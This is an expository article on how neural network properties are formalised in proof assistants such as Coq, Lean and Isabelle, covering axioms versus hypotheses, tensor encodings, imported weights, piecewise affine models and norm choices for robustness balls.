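# Formalising neural network robustness and learning in proof assistants: what is proved and what is assumed

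## What a proof assistant checks and what it takes on trust

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and then checks the proofs. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long proofs, and software engineers use them to prove that a compiler meets its specification. Since about 2017, researchers have also used them to prove properties of neural networks, for instance that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image close to a given one.

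A machine-checked proof starts from definitions and assumptions that people wrote, and those deserve as much attention as the conclusion. Two teams can both call a network "verified in Coq" even if one derived the result from the network's weights and the other assumed the hardest step.

A handful of systems matter for this work:

- Coq implements a logic with dependent types, which are types that can mention values, such as "vector of length 784". According to the Rocq 9.0 release page (2025), the project completed its change of name to Rocq on March 12, 2025. Official documents now carry the new name, while much of the work on neural networks appeared under the old one.
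- Lean rests on nearly the same logic as Coq, as its developers explain in Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and has a large mathematics library called Mathlib.
- Isabelle/HOL encodes higher-order logic, which has no dependent types, inside a generic prover called Isabelle.
- HOL Light is a compact implementation of higher-order logic.
- Agda is a dependently typed programming language in which people write programs and proofs side by side.
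- Imandra is an industrial prover for programs written in a subset of the language OCaml.

### The kernel

Most proof assistants have a kernel, the small part that accepts or rejects each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on how Lean's kernel works, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions of the logic.

Users rarely write proofs in the form that a kernel reads. They call tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or simplify a goal and produce a complete proof in the kernel's language. In Coq and Lean, that proof is an expression, the statement is a type, and the kernel checks that the expression has that type. A tactic can be complex or buggy, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The Lean manual therefore states that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, the guarantee that nobody can prove a false statement.

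Kernels differ in how much they have to check. Coq's kernel must confirm that every recursive function terminates, since a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 would make some number equal to its own successor, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The Rocq 9.1 release notes (2025) list a fix for a fault in this check that had led to inconsistencies.

### A small network

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The result, Wx + b, is an affine map of x. An activation function then acts on each entry, most often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually has no activation, so a network with two layers is

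f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Training sets the weights and biases. After training they are constants, and f is an ordinary function from lists of m numbers to lists of n numbers. A classifier has one output for each class, called that class's score, and it returns the class with the highest score.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, the rows of W₁ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), W₂ is the identity matrix, and all biases are zero. The scores are then max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). On the input (0.51, 0.50) they are 0.01 and 0, so the answer is class 1. Lowering x₁ by 0.02, to 0.49, makes the scores 0 and 0.01 and changes the answer to class 2.

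Every classifier must change its answer somewhere, so a change is a fault only if it happens in the wrong place. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that even very accurate image classifiers changed their answer when someone altered the pixels too slightly for a person to see. Testing cannot rule this out because too many inputs lie near any given one, but a proof can cover them all. For example, if the small network's input starts at (0.9, 0.1) and each coordinate moves by up to 0.3, then x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at most 0.4. The first score is therefore at least 0.2 and the second is 0, so the answer is always class 1.

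### Definitions, theorems, hypotheses and axioms

A definition gives a name to an expression. A theorem gives a name to a statement for which the kernel has accepted a proof. In notation close to Coq's, with R for the real numbers and Rmax for the larger of two numbers:

```
Definition relu (x : R) : R := Rmax 0 x.

Theorem relu_nonneg : forall x : R, 0 <= relu x.
Proof. intro x. unfold relu. apply Rmax_l. Qed.
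```

The words between Proof and Qed are tactics. The third applies Rmax_l, a library lemma that a number is never greater than the maximum of itself and another number. At Qed, the proof assistant sends the finished proof to its kernel.

A hypothesis is a condition written into a theorem, which whoever applies the theorem must establish:

```
Section Bounded.
  Variable f : R -> R.
  Hypothesis f_le_1 : forall x : R, f x <= 1.

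  Theorem relu_f_le_1 : forall x : R, relu (f x) <= 1.
  Proof. intro x. unfold relu. apply Rmax_lub. lra. apply f_le_1. Qed.
End Bounded.
```

When the section ends, Coq turns f and f_le_1 into explicit parts of the theorem, a step that the Rocq manual calls discharging. The theorem's statement then begins "for every function f, if f x is at most 1 for all x, then". To apply the theorem to a particular network, a user must first prove the bound for that network.

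An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof and that may serve anywhere afterwards:

```
Parameter net : R -> R.
Axiom net_le_1 : forall x : R, net x <= 1.

Theorem relu_net_le_1 : forall x : R, relu (net x) <= 1.
Proof. exact (relu_f_le_1 net net_le_1). Qed.
```

`Parameter` declares that `net` exists and has a certain type, without defining it. The final theorem depends on a bound that nobody has proved, but its statement does not show this, so the theorem looks unconditional.

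A false axiom does more damage than a false hypothesis. If a hypothesis is false of some network, the theorem is useless for that network, but nothing else is affected. A false axiom undermines every result that depends on it. For example, someone might run the real network once and add a second axiom, net 0 = 2. Together with the first axiom, this implies 2 ≤ 1, and from that every statement in the language can be proved. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual demonstrates the problem in two lines, with an axiom asserting a falsehood and then a theorem that 2 = 5. It adds that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

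### Listing the axioms

A theorem's statement may not show the axioms its proof depends on, so Coq and Lean each have a command that lists them. In Coq, `Print Assumptions relu_net_le_1` lists `net` and `net_le_1`, along with the axioms behind Coq's standard real numbers. The command includes indirect dependencies, so an axiom three libraries away still appears. According to the Rocq manual, it also reports uses of certain disabled safety checks, such as the one for termination. If a theorem has no such dependencies, the command prints "Closed under the global context".

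Lean's command is `#print axioms`. For a small function called nextOdd, the Lean manual shows this reply:

```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These three are the standard axioms of Lean's logic, and most ordinary mathematics uses some of them. Any other name needs an explanation. The name sorryAx means that a proof is missing somewhere, because Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a proof and carry on. The Lean developers note that the editor shows a blue check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on is unfinished.

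A name containing "_native" means that compiled code did part of the calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. This trust can be exploited. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, obtained those blue marks for a very short proof of the theorem by exploiting a fault in a low-level string function. The kernel itself was sound, and `#print axioms` revealed the trick by listing an extra axiom that recorded the reliance on the compiler.

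The listing command, Print Assumptions, can also fail in contrived cases. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a fault in versions up to 9.2.0. If a user turns off the check that blocks paradoxes of self-containing types, proves a false statement, and passes it through a particular module feature, Print Assumptions reports no problem. A separate program, coqchk, rejects the compiled file.

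### What the list leaves out

Print Assumptions does not list the bound on f for relu_f_le_1, because the bound has become part of the statement. In a Lean community discussion (2022), Yakov Pechersky gave an extreme example, a lemma that takes 1 = 2 as a hypothesis and concludes 3 = 4. Lean reports no axioms for it. A theorem about neural networks can therefore have a clean axiom list even if its hypotheses hold for no network anyone has trained, so readers need to read the whole statement to see what it assumes.

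The list also omits definitions. If relu had been defined with Rmin instead of Rmax, the kernel would have accepted the definition, and also a proof that relu x is never positive. Vacuous statements are harder to spot. "The answer is the same for every input within distance ε" is true of every network when ε is −1, since no input lies within a negative distance. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that people can easily name a complicated statement TheRiemannHypothesis when it states something else, and that Lean's flexible syntax lets them redefine the natural numbers used in a theorem that looks familiar.

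Neural networks add a difficulty that pure mathematics lacks, because they are trained outside the proof assistant and a program has to import their weights. If the importer transposes a matrix, the kernel will accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Running a program outside the proof assistant also means trusting the compiler that turns it into machine code and the processor that runs it. Print Assumptions lists none of these dependencies.

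The trusted base of a result is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold: kernel, axioms, compilers, importers, outside solvers and hardware. The kernel is the best tested of these, but it can still have bugs. The Coq developers keep a public record of critical bugs going back to version 8.0. In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, according to an advisory published by Openwall (2026). The Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026), from the same month, describe a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove anything. In September, the Lean 4.34.0 release notes (2026) reported three more ways to prove a falsehood, two due to bugs in the kernel and one due to a bug in the software beneath it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models.

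The three September exploits all needed deliberately constructed input. In a proof written in good faith, an error is much more likely to come from a mistaken definition than from a kernel bug. Kernel bugs are a greater concern when an AI system wrote the proof and nobody has read it, a case that the Lean manual groups with malicious proofs. Lean has a tool for such cases called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof has exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels. If the trusted person wrote the wrong statement, comparator will not detect the mistake.

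### Four kinds of claim

People use the phrase "verified neural network" for claims of four kinds, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of another.

A theorem about learning in general, rather than about a particular network, may state that a training method converges for every loss function of a certain shape, or that a classifier from a small enough family rarely does much worse on new data than on its training sample. The theorem's practical value depends almost entirely on whether its hypotheses hold, such as that the examples are independent draws from one source, and a proof assistant cannot check where a dataset came from.

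The correctness of an algorithm is a claim about how a procedure behaves on all inputs. For example, a routine might take any weights, any biases and a range for each input, and return a range for each score. Given the small network and the ranges 0.6 to 1.2 and −0.2 to 0.4, it might return 0.2 to 1.4 for the first score and exactly 0 for the second. The theorem to prove is that the true scores always lie inside the returned ranges. A routine that always returned the range from minus infinity to plus infinity would also satisfy this theorem, so a correct algorithm is not necessarily useful.

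A property of one trained network, viewed as a mathematical function, depends on that network's specific weights. One example is that the small network answers class 1 everywhere within 0.3 of (0.9, 0.1), and the argument for it used exact real arithmetic. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, shows how such a property supports a larger proof. Her example is a car whose network sets the acceleration as it follows another car. One lemma establishes that the network brakes hard enough under stated conditions. A second shows that any function with this property, once joined to the code that scales its inputs and outputs, behaves acceptably as a controller. A third shows that the cars never collide if the controller behaves this way. The second lemma takes the network's property as a hypothesis, so it can be true, and its proof can depend on no questionable axioms, even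 if the actual network in the car lacks that property.

People usually want to know that a property holds for the program that runs the network, but this is the hardest claim to prove. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every step, and it may add the terms of a long sum in a different order from the one in the proof. Verification tools commonly analyse a separate translation of the network into an exchange format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point to published discrepancies between such representations and argue that verification should either analyse the actual program or come with a guarantee that its results apply to that program.

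## How tensors and trained networks are represented

Defining a network in a proof assistant requires choosing how to store arrays of numbers and how to describe the connections between layers, then importing the trained weights. These choices determine which mistakes the type checker will catch. Proof or testing must rule out the rest.

### Arrays and their shapes

A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed list of dimensions, called its shape. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has shape (28, 28), and a batch of 100 such images has shape (100, 28, 28). Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch check shapes only when a program runs, and they allow some operations on arrays whose shapes differ. For example, if a program subtracts an array of shape (3, 1) from one of shape (3), PyTorch expands both to 3 by 3 and returns a 3-by-3 array, a convention known as broadcasting. A programmer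 who meant to compare three predictions with three targets therefore gets nine differences and no error message.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, present TorchLean, a Lean library for writing, running and verifying neural networks. They put the shape into the type. Up to notation, their definition is:

```
inductive Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type
  | scalar (x : α) : Tensor α .scalar
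  | dim {n : Nat} {s : Shape} (entry : Fin n → Tensor α s) :
      Tensor α (.dim n s)
```

Here `α` is the type of the entries. A shape is either `scalar` or `dim n s`, which stands for `n` copies of the shape `s`, so the image has shape `dim 28 (dim 28 scalar)`. `Fin n` is Lean's type of natural numbers below `n`. A tensor of shape `dim n s` is therefore a function from `Fin n` to tensors of shape `s`. The function is total, meaning that it has a value at every index in `Fin n`, and `Fin n` contains no out-of-range index.

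A linear layer takes a weight tensor with d_out rows and d_in columns. Its type fixes the input length at d_in, so an input of any other length causes a type error before a proof can begin. Broadcasting is available only as an explicit operation with its own type. The scalar type α can vary, so the same definition of the layer works with real numbers in proofs, 32-bit floating-point numbers in execution and intervals in bound calculations.

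Representing tensors as functions simplifies proofs, since two tensors are equal if they agree at every index, regardless of whether memory stores the array by rows or by columns. It is less convenient for computing because each training step defines the new weights in terms of the old ones, so after a thousand steps, reading one weight could mean evaluating a thousand nested functions. George and colleagues therefore provide an operation called materialisation, which rebuilds a tensor as an ordinary array with the same entries.

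Coq also has dependent types, and its libraries use them in different ways. Coquelicot, a library for real analysis, defines a matrix with m rows and n columns as nested pairs of numbers, with m and n in the type. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) adds column vectors (one-column matrices), a dot product, and operations for stacking vectors and building block matrices. Coquelicot accepts any natural number as an index and returns a default value supplied by the caller when the index is too large. Mathematical Components (MathComp), another large Coq library, also includes a matrix's size in its type, but accepts only indices within range.

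A matrix has only two dimensions, and specifications of networks often need more. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues therefore wrote a new tensor library for MathComp, which they needed to export specifications from Vehicle, a language whose tensor types include each tensor's dimensions (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, 2026). MLCert, a Coq system by Bagnall and Stewart for proofs about generalisation, introduces its vectors through axioms instead of defining them.

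Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types, so users cannot define a type "tensor of shape s" where s is an ordinary value. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) uses three substitutes for such a type.

The simplest substitute is a list of numbers for a vector and a list of lists for a matrix. The types record no sizes, so Brucker and Stell define a separate test for each layer. A dense layer, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, passes if:

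- it has at least one neuron and at least one input;
- it has as many biases and as many rows of weights as neurons;
- every row is as long as the incoming vector;
- its activation function appears in the network's table of such functions.

The function that computes a layer runs this test first and returns `None`, Isabelle's marker for a missing result, if the layer fails it. Without the test, a size mismatch could go unnoticed, because the function pairs inputs with weights using Isabelle's `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list. Brucker and Stell also define a version without the test and prove that it gives the same result whenever the sizes are consistent.

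The second substitute is a matrix type from an existing Isabelle library, in which each matrix records its number of rows and columns. Because these sizes are part of the value and not the type, Isabelle accepts the product of a vector and a matrix whose sizes don't match. The definition ignores the remaining rows of the matrix if the vector is too short, but if the vector is too long, the sum runs past the end of a column and includes numbers that the definitions leave unspecified. A useful theorem about this product therefore needs a hypothesis that the sizes match.

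The third substitute, `fixed_mat`, encodes a size as a type with that many elements, such as Isabelle's type named 285 for the size 285. The type checker then ensures that multiplication takes an n-by-m matrix and an m-by-k matrix and returns an n-by-k matrix. Brucker and Stell use `fixed_mat` to prove Lipschitz bounds, which limit how far an output can move when the input moves. Isabelle's theory of normed spaces requires a type with a single zero and an addition that works for any two elements, whereas a type containing matrices of all sizes has a different zero for each size. However, `fixed_mat` gives layers of different widths different types, so one Isabelle list cannot hold them all, because its elements must share a type.

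The encodings differ in how they handle two common mistakes:

| Encoding | Multiplying by a vector of the wrong length | Reading an entry past the end |
|---|---|---|
| TorchLean tensors (Lean) | Type error | No such index exists |
| MathComp matrices (Coq) | Type error | No such index exists |
| Coquelicot matrices and column vectors (Coq) | Type error | Gives the caller's default value |
| Lists (Isabelle) | The layer function returns `None` | Gives an unspecified value |
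| Matrices that record their size (Isabelle) | Accepted, so theorems need a hypothesis | Gives an unspecified value |
| `fixed_mat` (Isabelle) | Type error | Gives an unspecified value |

No shape system catches a mistake that preserves the shape, so a valid certificate can apply to a computation that nobody intended. A 100-by-100 weight matrix has the same shape after it is transposed, and a controller that receives speed and distance in the wrong order still receives two numbers. George and colleagues list padding conventions, attention masks and the choice of batch axis among the details that can go wrong in this way.

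### Trees, lists, graphs and opaque functions

The formula W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is a tree. The final addition is at the root, its two arguments are branches, and the input x is a leaf. Trees are easy to reason about by induction, but they must duplicate any value that is used more than once. Many modern networks contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in x + g(x). The tree for this sum contains two copies of whatever computes x, so thirty such layers in a row need about a billion copies of the original input.

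A list of layers is simpler still. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the format suits plain feedforward networks but can represent a skip connection only inside a single layer. TensorFlow and PyTorch both offer this format. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose it for their Coq model and expect it to remain useful for feedforward networks even if someone builds a more general graph-based model.

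In a graph, each intermediate value has a name, and any later operation can refer to it. Each node of a TorchLean graph records an operation, such as a matrix product or a ReLU, and the shapes involved. The graph has no cycles, so Lean can evaluate each node after the nodes it depends on. Every well-typed graph therefore defines a total function, and proofs can use induction on the list of nodes.

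TorchLean uses the same graph to run a network, compute its derivatives and bound its outputs. This removes the risk that somebody verifies one translation of a network and runs another. It does not cover everything that happens on a graphics processor, because TorchLean calls the fast routines there through an interface to outside code. George and colleagues present those routines as boundaries of the system, not as verified parts of it.

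Vehicle exports only the network's type and specification to the proof assistant, which treats the network as an opaque function, meaning that its definition is hidden or absent. Daggitt and colleagues leave out the network's internals because, they argue, the parts of a trained network have no meaning that a person could reason about, unlike the equations for a car's position and speed.

### A network as a list of flat pieces

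Aleksandrov and Völlinger instead turn the whole network into one explicit function. A function is piecewise affine if finitely many regions with flat sides cover its domain and it has the form Mx + b on each region. ReLU and all affine maps are piecewise affine, and so is any composition of piecewise affine functions. A network built from these layers is therefore piecewise affine. Their Coq development constructs the explicit function and proves that it agrees with the network.

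The construction starts with a linear constraint, which consists of a vector c and a number b and holds at a point x if c · x ≤ b. A polyhedron is a finite list of constraints, and a point lies in it if it satisfies them all. A piecewise affine function from vectors of length m to vectors of length n is then a record with two fields, here in abbreviated notation:

```
Record PWAF (m n : nat) := {
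  body : list (polyhedron m * (matrix n m * colvec n));
  prop : univalence body
}.
```

The first field lists the pieces, each with its polyhedron, matrix M and vector b. The second holds a proof that any two pieces agree wherever their polyhedra overlap. Constructing a `PWAF` requires this proof. Evaluating the function at x means searching the list for a polyhedron that contains x and applying that piece's affine map. If no polyhedron contains x, the function has no value there.

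For a single number, ReLU has two pieces. The left one has the constraint x ≤ 0 and gives 0, and the right one has the constraint −x ≤ 0 and gives x. They overlap only at 0, where both give 0. Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove this to complete the record.

Every constraint uses ≤ rather than <, because linear programming tools usually work with such constraints. Neighbouring pieces therefore share their border and must have the same value there, which excludes discontinuous functions. One of Brucker and Stell's example networks uses the binary step function, which is 0 up to and including zero and 1 above it. With closed pieces on both sides, one piece would give 0 at the border and the other would give 1, so the proof of agreement that Coq requires would be impossible. The record also cannot express smooth curves such as the sigmoid, or periodic functions, which would need infinitely many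 pieces.

#### Building a layer

A ReLU layer applies the single-number ReLU function to each entry of a vector. Aleksandrov and Völlinger build this layer using concatenation, which applies a function f to the top part of a vector and a function g to the bottom part. Concatenation pairs each piece of f with each piece of g. For each pair, it combines the constraints into one list, padding them with zeros so that they apply to the longer vector, and places the two matrices as diagonal blocks in a larger one. A layer with n + 1 entries is the concatenation of a single ReLU with a layer of n entries.

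The order matters because these dependent types include the size. Coq computes 1 + n to the successor of n automatically, so the types match. With the single ReLU at the bottom, the size would be n + 1. Coq can prove that this is the same number, but not by computation alone, so it would reject the definition without an explicit conversion.

#### Joining layers

Composition applies f after g. Suppose that g has a piece with polyhedron P, matrix M and vector b, and that f has a piece with polyhedron Q, matrix N and vector d. The combined piece must contain exactly those points x that lie in P and that g sends into Q. The constraints of P carry over unchanged. A constraint c · y ≤ e of Q applies to y = Mx + b, so it becomes

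(cᵀM) · x ≤ e − c · b.

On the combined piece, the function is N(Mx + b) + d, so its matrix is NM and its vector is Nb + d. Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove that if g has a value at x and f has a value at g(x), then the composed function has the value f(g(x)) at x.

Take the small network again, with scores max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Its affine layer has one piece and its two ReLUs give four, so the whole network becomes:

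| Constraints | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, stated twice | 0 | x₂ − x₁ |
| x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0, stated twice | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ |

The input (0.9, 0.1) satisfies only the constraints in the third row, so its scores are 0.8 and 0. The first and last rows apply only on the line x₁ = x₂, where all four pieces give zero for both scores. The construction keeps these two rows, although they add nothing to the function.

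#### The theorem and its condition

In the Coq model, a network is a list-like structure with four kinds of layer: an output layer, a piecewise affine layer, a plain layer that can contain any Coq function on real vectors, and an unknown layer used as a placeholder. The types require each layer's input size to match the previous layer's output size. The output layer is an exception because its input and output sizes are independent. The model evaluates it with `flex_dim_copy`, a variant of the identity function, so the type alone does not guarantee that the last computed vector has the declared output length.

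The transformation goes through the layers and composes them. It returns nothing if it meets a plain or unknown layer. In abbreviated notation, the main theorem is:

```
transform N = Some F ->
in_domain F x ->
(value F x y <-> eval N x = Some y)
```

If the transformation turns the network N into F, and x is in F's domain, then F(x) = y exactly when N outputs y on input x.

The theorem assumes the condition on x, so it would also hold for a transformation that always produced an empty list of pieces, because no input would then lie in the domain of F. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point this out and note that a further proof is needed that the polyhedra cover every input on which the network is defined. Without that proof, a result that every value F takes near an image has the right class could be true only because F has no values there.

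For networks made only of affine and ReLU layers, the missing proof looks short. Every real number satisfies x ≤ 0 or −x ≤ 0, so a single ReLU has a value everywhere. The theorems about concatenation and composition already show that the combined function has a value wherever its parts do, so an induction over the layers should complete the proof. Until someone writes it, each user of the theorem has to show that the inputs of interest lie in the domain.

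#### The number of pieces

Concatenation combines every piece of one function with every piece of the other, so the numbers of pieces multiply. One ReLU has 2 pieces, so a layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ. Composition also multiplies the numbers of pieces, so a network with N ReLUs in total has 2ᴺ. Twenty ReLUs give 1,048,576 pieces, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Most of these pieces are empty or degenerate. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. The Coq construction keeps the empty polyhedra, because finding them would require solving a system of inequalities for each polyhedron.

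The growth does not affect the theorem, since Coq can check a general statement about the transformation without listing the pieces of any network. It becomes a problem when someone applies the theorem to a particular network, so a practical version would have to avoid writing out the full list of pieces. The single function helps because questions about each piece involve only linear inequalities, which Coq's `lra` tactic or an outside solver can handle. Aleksandrov and Völlinger leave encoding the questions for these tools to future work.

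### Two models in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell model feedforward networks in two ways in Isabelle/HOL. One model describes individual neurons and the connections between them, as textbooks do. The other describes whole layers, as TensorFlow does.

In the graph model, each neuron has an activation function, a bias and an identifying number, and each edge has a weight. The graph may not contain loops or two edges between the same pair of neurons. Identifying numbers must increase along every edge, which excludes cycles and makes it easier to prove that calculations end.

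The prediction function finds the value on an edge by computing the neuron at its source, which requires the values on all the edges into that neuron, and so on back to the inputs. It collects the incoming values in a set. A plain Isabelle set would count two incoming values of 0.5 only once, so Brucker and Stell pair each value with the number of the neuron it came from. The function also treats the graph as a tree, computing a neuron again for every path from it to the output.

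This prediction function supports only activation functions that act on one number at a time, so it does not support softmax, which turns a whole vector of scores into proportions. The same theory contains a more general prediction function for graphs, but it is a stub that always returns an error.

The layer model has input, output, dense and activation layers. Brucker and Stell put its requirements in a locale, an Isabelle feature that adds a shared set of assumptions to every theorem inside it. The first layer must be an input layer, the last must be an output layer, and every layer between them must be a dense or activation layer. Activation functions must return a vector of the same length as their input, and layer sizes must be consistent. Under these assumptions, they prove that the network gives a prediction exactly when the input has the declared length.

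A neighbouring lemma about the length of the output is much weaker than it appears. It states that there is some list y such that, if the network's prediction is y, then y has the declared output length. Any list of the right length makes this true, whatever the network does. A user would need the statement to hold for every y. Another lemma in the same theory proves that an output layer returns only vectors of its declared length, so the flaw is in the wording of the first lemma, not in the model.

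The layer model has a list version and a matrix version. Brucker and Stell recommend lists for verifying a particular network, because Isabelle can execute them efficiently, and matrices for reasoning about networks in general. They define conversions in both directions and prove that each undoes the other on consistent networks. The conversion has to transpose every weight matrix, because the list version stores one row of weights for each neuron and the matrix version stores one column. Brucker and Stell also prove that a network and its converted form make the same prediction for every input of the right length, which rules out a mistake in the transposition.

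The equivalence holds for numbers from any commutative ring, such as the reals or the rationals, where addition and multiplication obey the usual laws. Floating-point numbers do not form a ring, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). The theorem therefore does not show that the two versions would agree in a program that rounds.

The introduction to *Formalizing Neural Networks* also announces an equivalence between the graph model and the layer model, but the theories connecting them contain no theorem that their predictions are equal. These theories prove facts about connections, for example that the function for adding a dense layer joins every neuron on one side to every neuron on the other. That lemma does not involve the weights, so it cannot show that the new layer computes what a dense layer should.

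### Importing a trained network

The kernel cannot compare an imported network with the original, so a proof about a trained network assumes that the program used to import the weights did so correctly.

Bagnall and Stewart used a Python script to convert PyTorch networks into definitions for their Coq system. As Aleksandrov and Völlinger note, nothing guarantees that this conversion is correct. Anyone who applies a proof about the converted network to the original assumes that the script reads the right weights, puts them in the right order and converts the numbers properly. They also assume that PyTorch exports the weights correctly.

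Brucker and Stell add an Isabelle command that reads networks from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. TensorFlow.js stores a network as a text file describing the layers and a binary file holding the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The command decodes both files and generates the Isabelle definitions, then tries to prove for each network that its definitions satisfy the assumptions of the locale.

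This proof shows that the imported network is consistent, but not that it is the right one. TensorFlow stores the weights of a layer with nine inputs and three neurons as nine rows of three, while the list model needs three rows of nine. If the importer did not transpose them, the consistency proof would fail. But the proof would still succeed if the importer made this mistake in a layer with as many neurons as inputs.

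Brucker and Stell therefore also compare predictions. They import test inputs together with TensorFlow's outputs and prove that the Isabelle network gives nearly the same results. For a small network that reads compass directions from 3-by-3-pixel images, they check that the outputs agree to within 0.001 on four inputs. They need the tolerance because Isabelle calculates with exact real numbers and TensorFlow rounds. Such a comparison would expose most transposed matrices, but it is still a test that covers only the inputs in the file.

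Importing a network can change its weights slightly. In one documented import, the same weight appears as 0.04108836501836777 in the description of the network and as 0.041088365 in the decoded weights. The difference, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, is far too small to matter in most applications, but a theorem about the decoded weights is strictly about a slightly different network from the one described.

What has been proved about an imported network's consistency depends on which setting was active. By default, Isabelle evaluates the conditions using normalisation by evaluation. The `eval` setting is often much faster, but it translates the conditions into program code and runs that code, so the result depends on the code generator and its configuration. Brucker and Stell use `eval` for the imports in their examples. The `safe` setting avoids the code generator. With `sorry`, Isabelle accepts the statements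 without proof, and with `skip` it does not generate them.

A verified converter can replace some of this trust with a theorem that covers every network it accepts. Aleksandrov and Völlinger translate networks into their Coq model with a converter that Gummersbach developed in a 2023 bachelor's thesis at the Technische Universität Berlin. It reads the ONNX exchange format, which most frameworks can produce. Gummersbach wrote most of the converter in Coq and verified its core functionality, so users don't have to check that part of the conversion for each new network.

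Users must still trust the parts outside the verified core, as well as the earlier export from PyTorch or another framework to ONNX. George and colleagues describe how that export can go wrong. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations that occur, so they can miss a branch that a different input would have taken. ONNX also revises its operations between versions, so a file's meaning depends on the version it declares. A converter's correctness theorem can only relate two formal objects, so it needs a Coq definition of what an ONNX file means. Coq cannot establish whether that definition matches the ONNX standard, or whether the program that runs the network follows the standard. The Coq model also uses exact real numbers, so it does not account for rounding.

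## How epsilon-balls and robustness are defined

A robustness theorem covers every input close to a given one. Stating it requires choosing a distance function on inputs, a radius ε and a condition on the network's outputs. The proof assistant's kernel accepts any choice of the three, so a poor choice can result in a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Norms and balls

A norm gives each vector a length, and the distance between two inputs x and c is the length of x − c. The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm are

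‖v‖∞ = max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|)

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

The vector (3, 4) has maximum norm 4 and Euclidean norm 5.

The closed ball of radius ε around a centre c, or ε-ball, contains every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε. Under the maximum norm it is a cube, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. Under the Euclidean norm it is round, and a large change in one coordinate limits how much the others can change. The round ball fits inside the cube of the same radius, and in high dimensions the cube is far bigger. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, the corners of the cube are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre, in Euclidean distance, as the surface of the round ball.

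In Lean, a vector of n real numbers usually has the type `Fin n → ℝ`, a function from indices to numbers. Mathlib's *Product of normed groups and other constructions* gives this type the maximum norm and proves that, for r ≥ 0, ‖x‖ ≤ r exactly when every coordinate has absolute value at most r. Mathlib's *Product of pseudometric spaces* proves the matching lemma for balls, that a closed ball of radius r ≥ 0 is a product of intervals. The condition on r is needed for the case n = 0, where a ball of negative radius is empty but the product of no intervals contains one vector, the vector with no coordinates.

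Lean's notation ‖x‖ picks the norm from the type of x. Ordinary vectors already have the maximum norm, so Mathlib puts the Euclidean norm on a copy of the type, as Mathlib's *L^p distance on finite products of metric spaces* explains. The same notation therefore has two meanings:

```
‖(x : Fin n → ℝ)‖                   -- maximum norm
‖(x : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n))‖    -- Euclidean norm
```

In Lean, ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε defines a cube for ordinary vectors, because Mathlib gives them the sup norm. Someone who assumes the norm is Euclidean will prove a theorem about a cube instead of a round ball, and Lean gives no warning. The message for the Mathlib change *chore(topology,analysis): make the sup metric and norm computable* describes this as "a common source of confusion".

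The effect of using the maximum norm in place of the Euclidean norm depends on where the norm appears. In the premise of a robustness theorem, it makes the theorem stronger than intended, because the cube contains the Euclidean ball. In a bound on the outputs, it makes the theorem weaker. In a Lipschitz bound, it can make a true statement false. For example, the function that adds up 784 pixels and divides by 28 has a smallest Lipschitz bound of 1 under the Euclidean norm. Under the maximum norm, the bound must be at least 28, because raising every pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 2.8. If an engineer computed the bound 1 with an outside tool and entered it as an axiom about this function on ordinary vectors, the whole development would be inconsistent.

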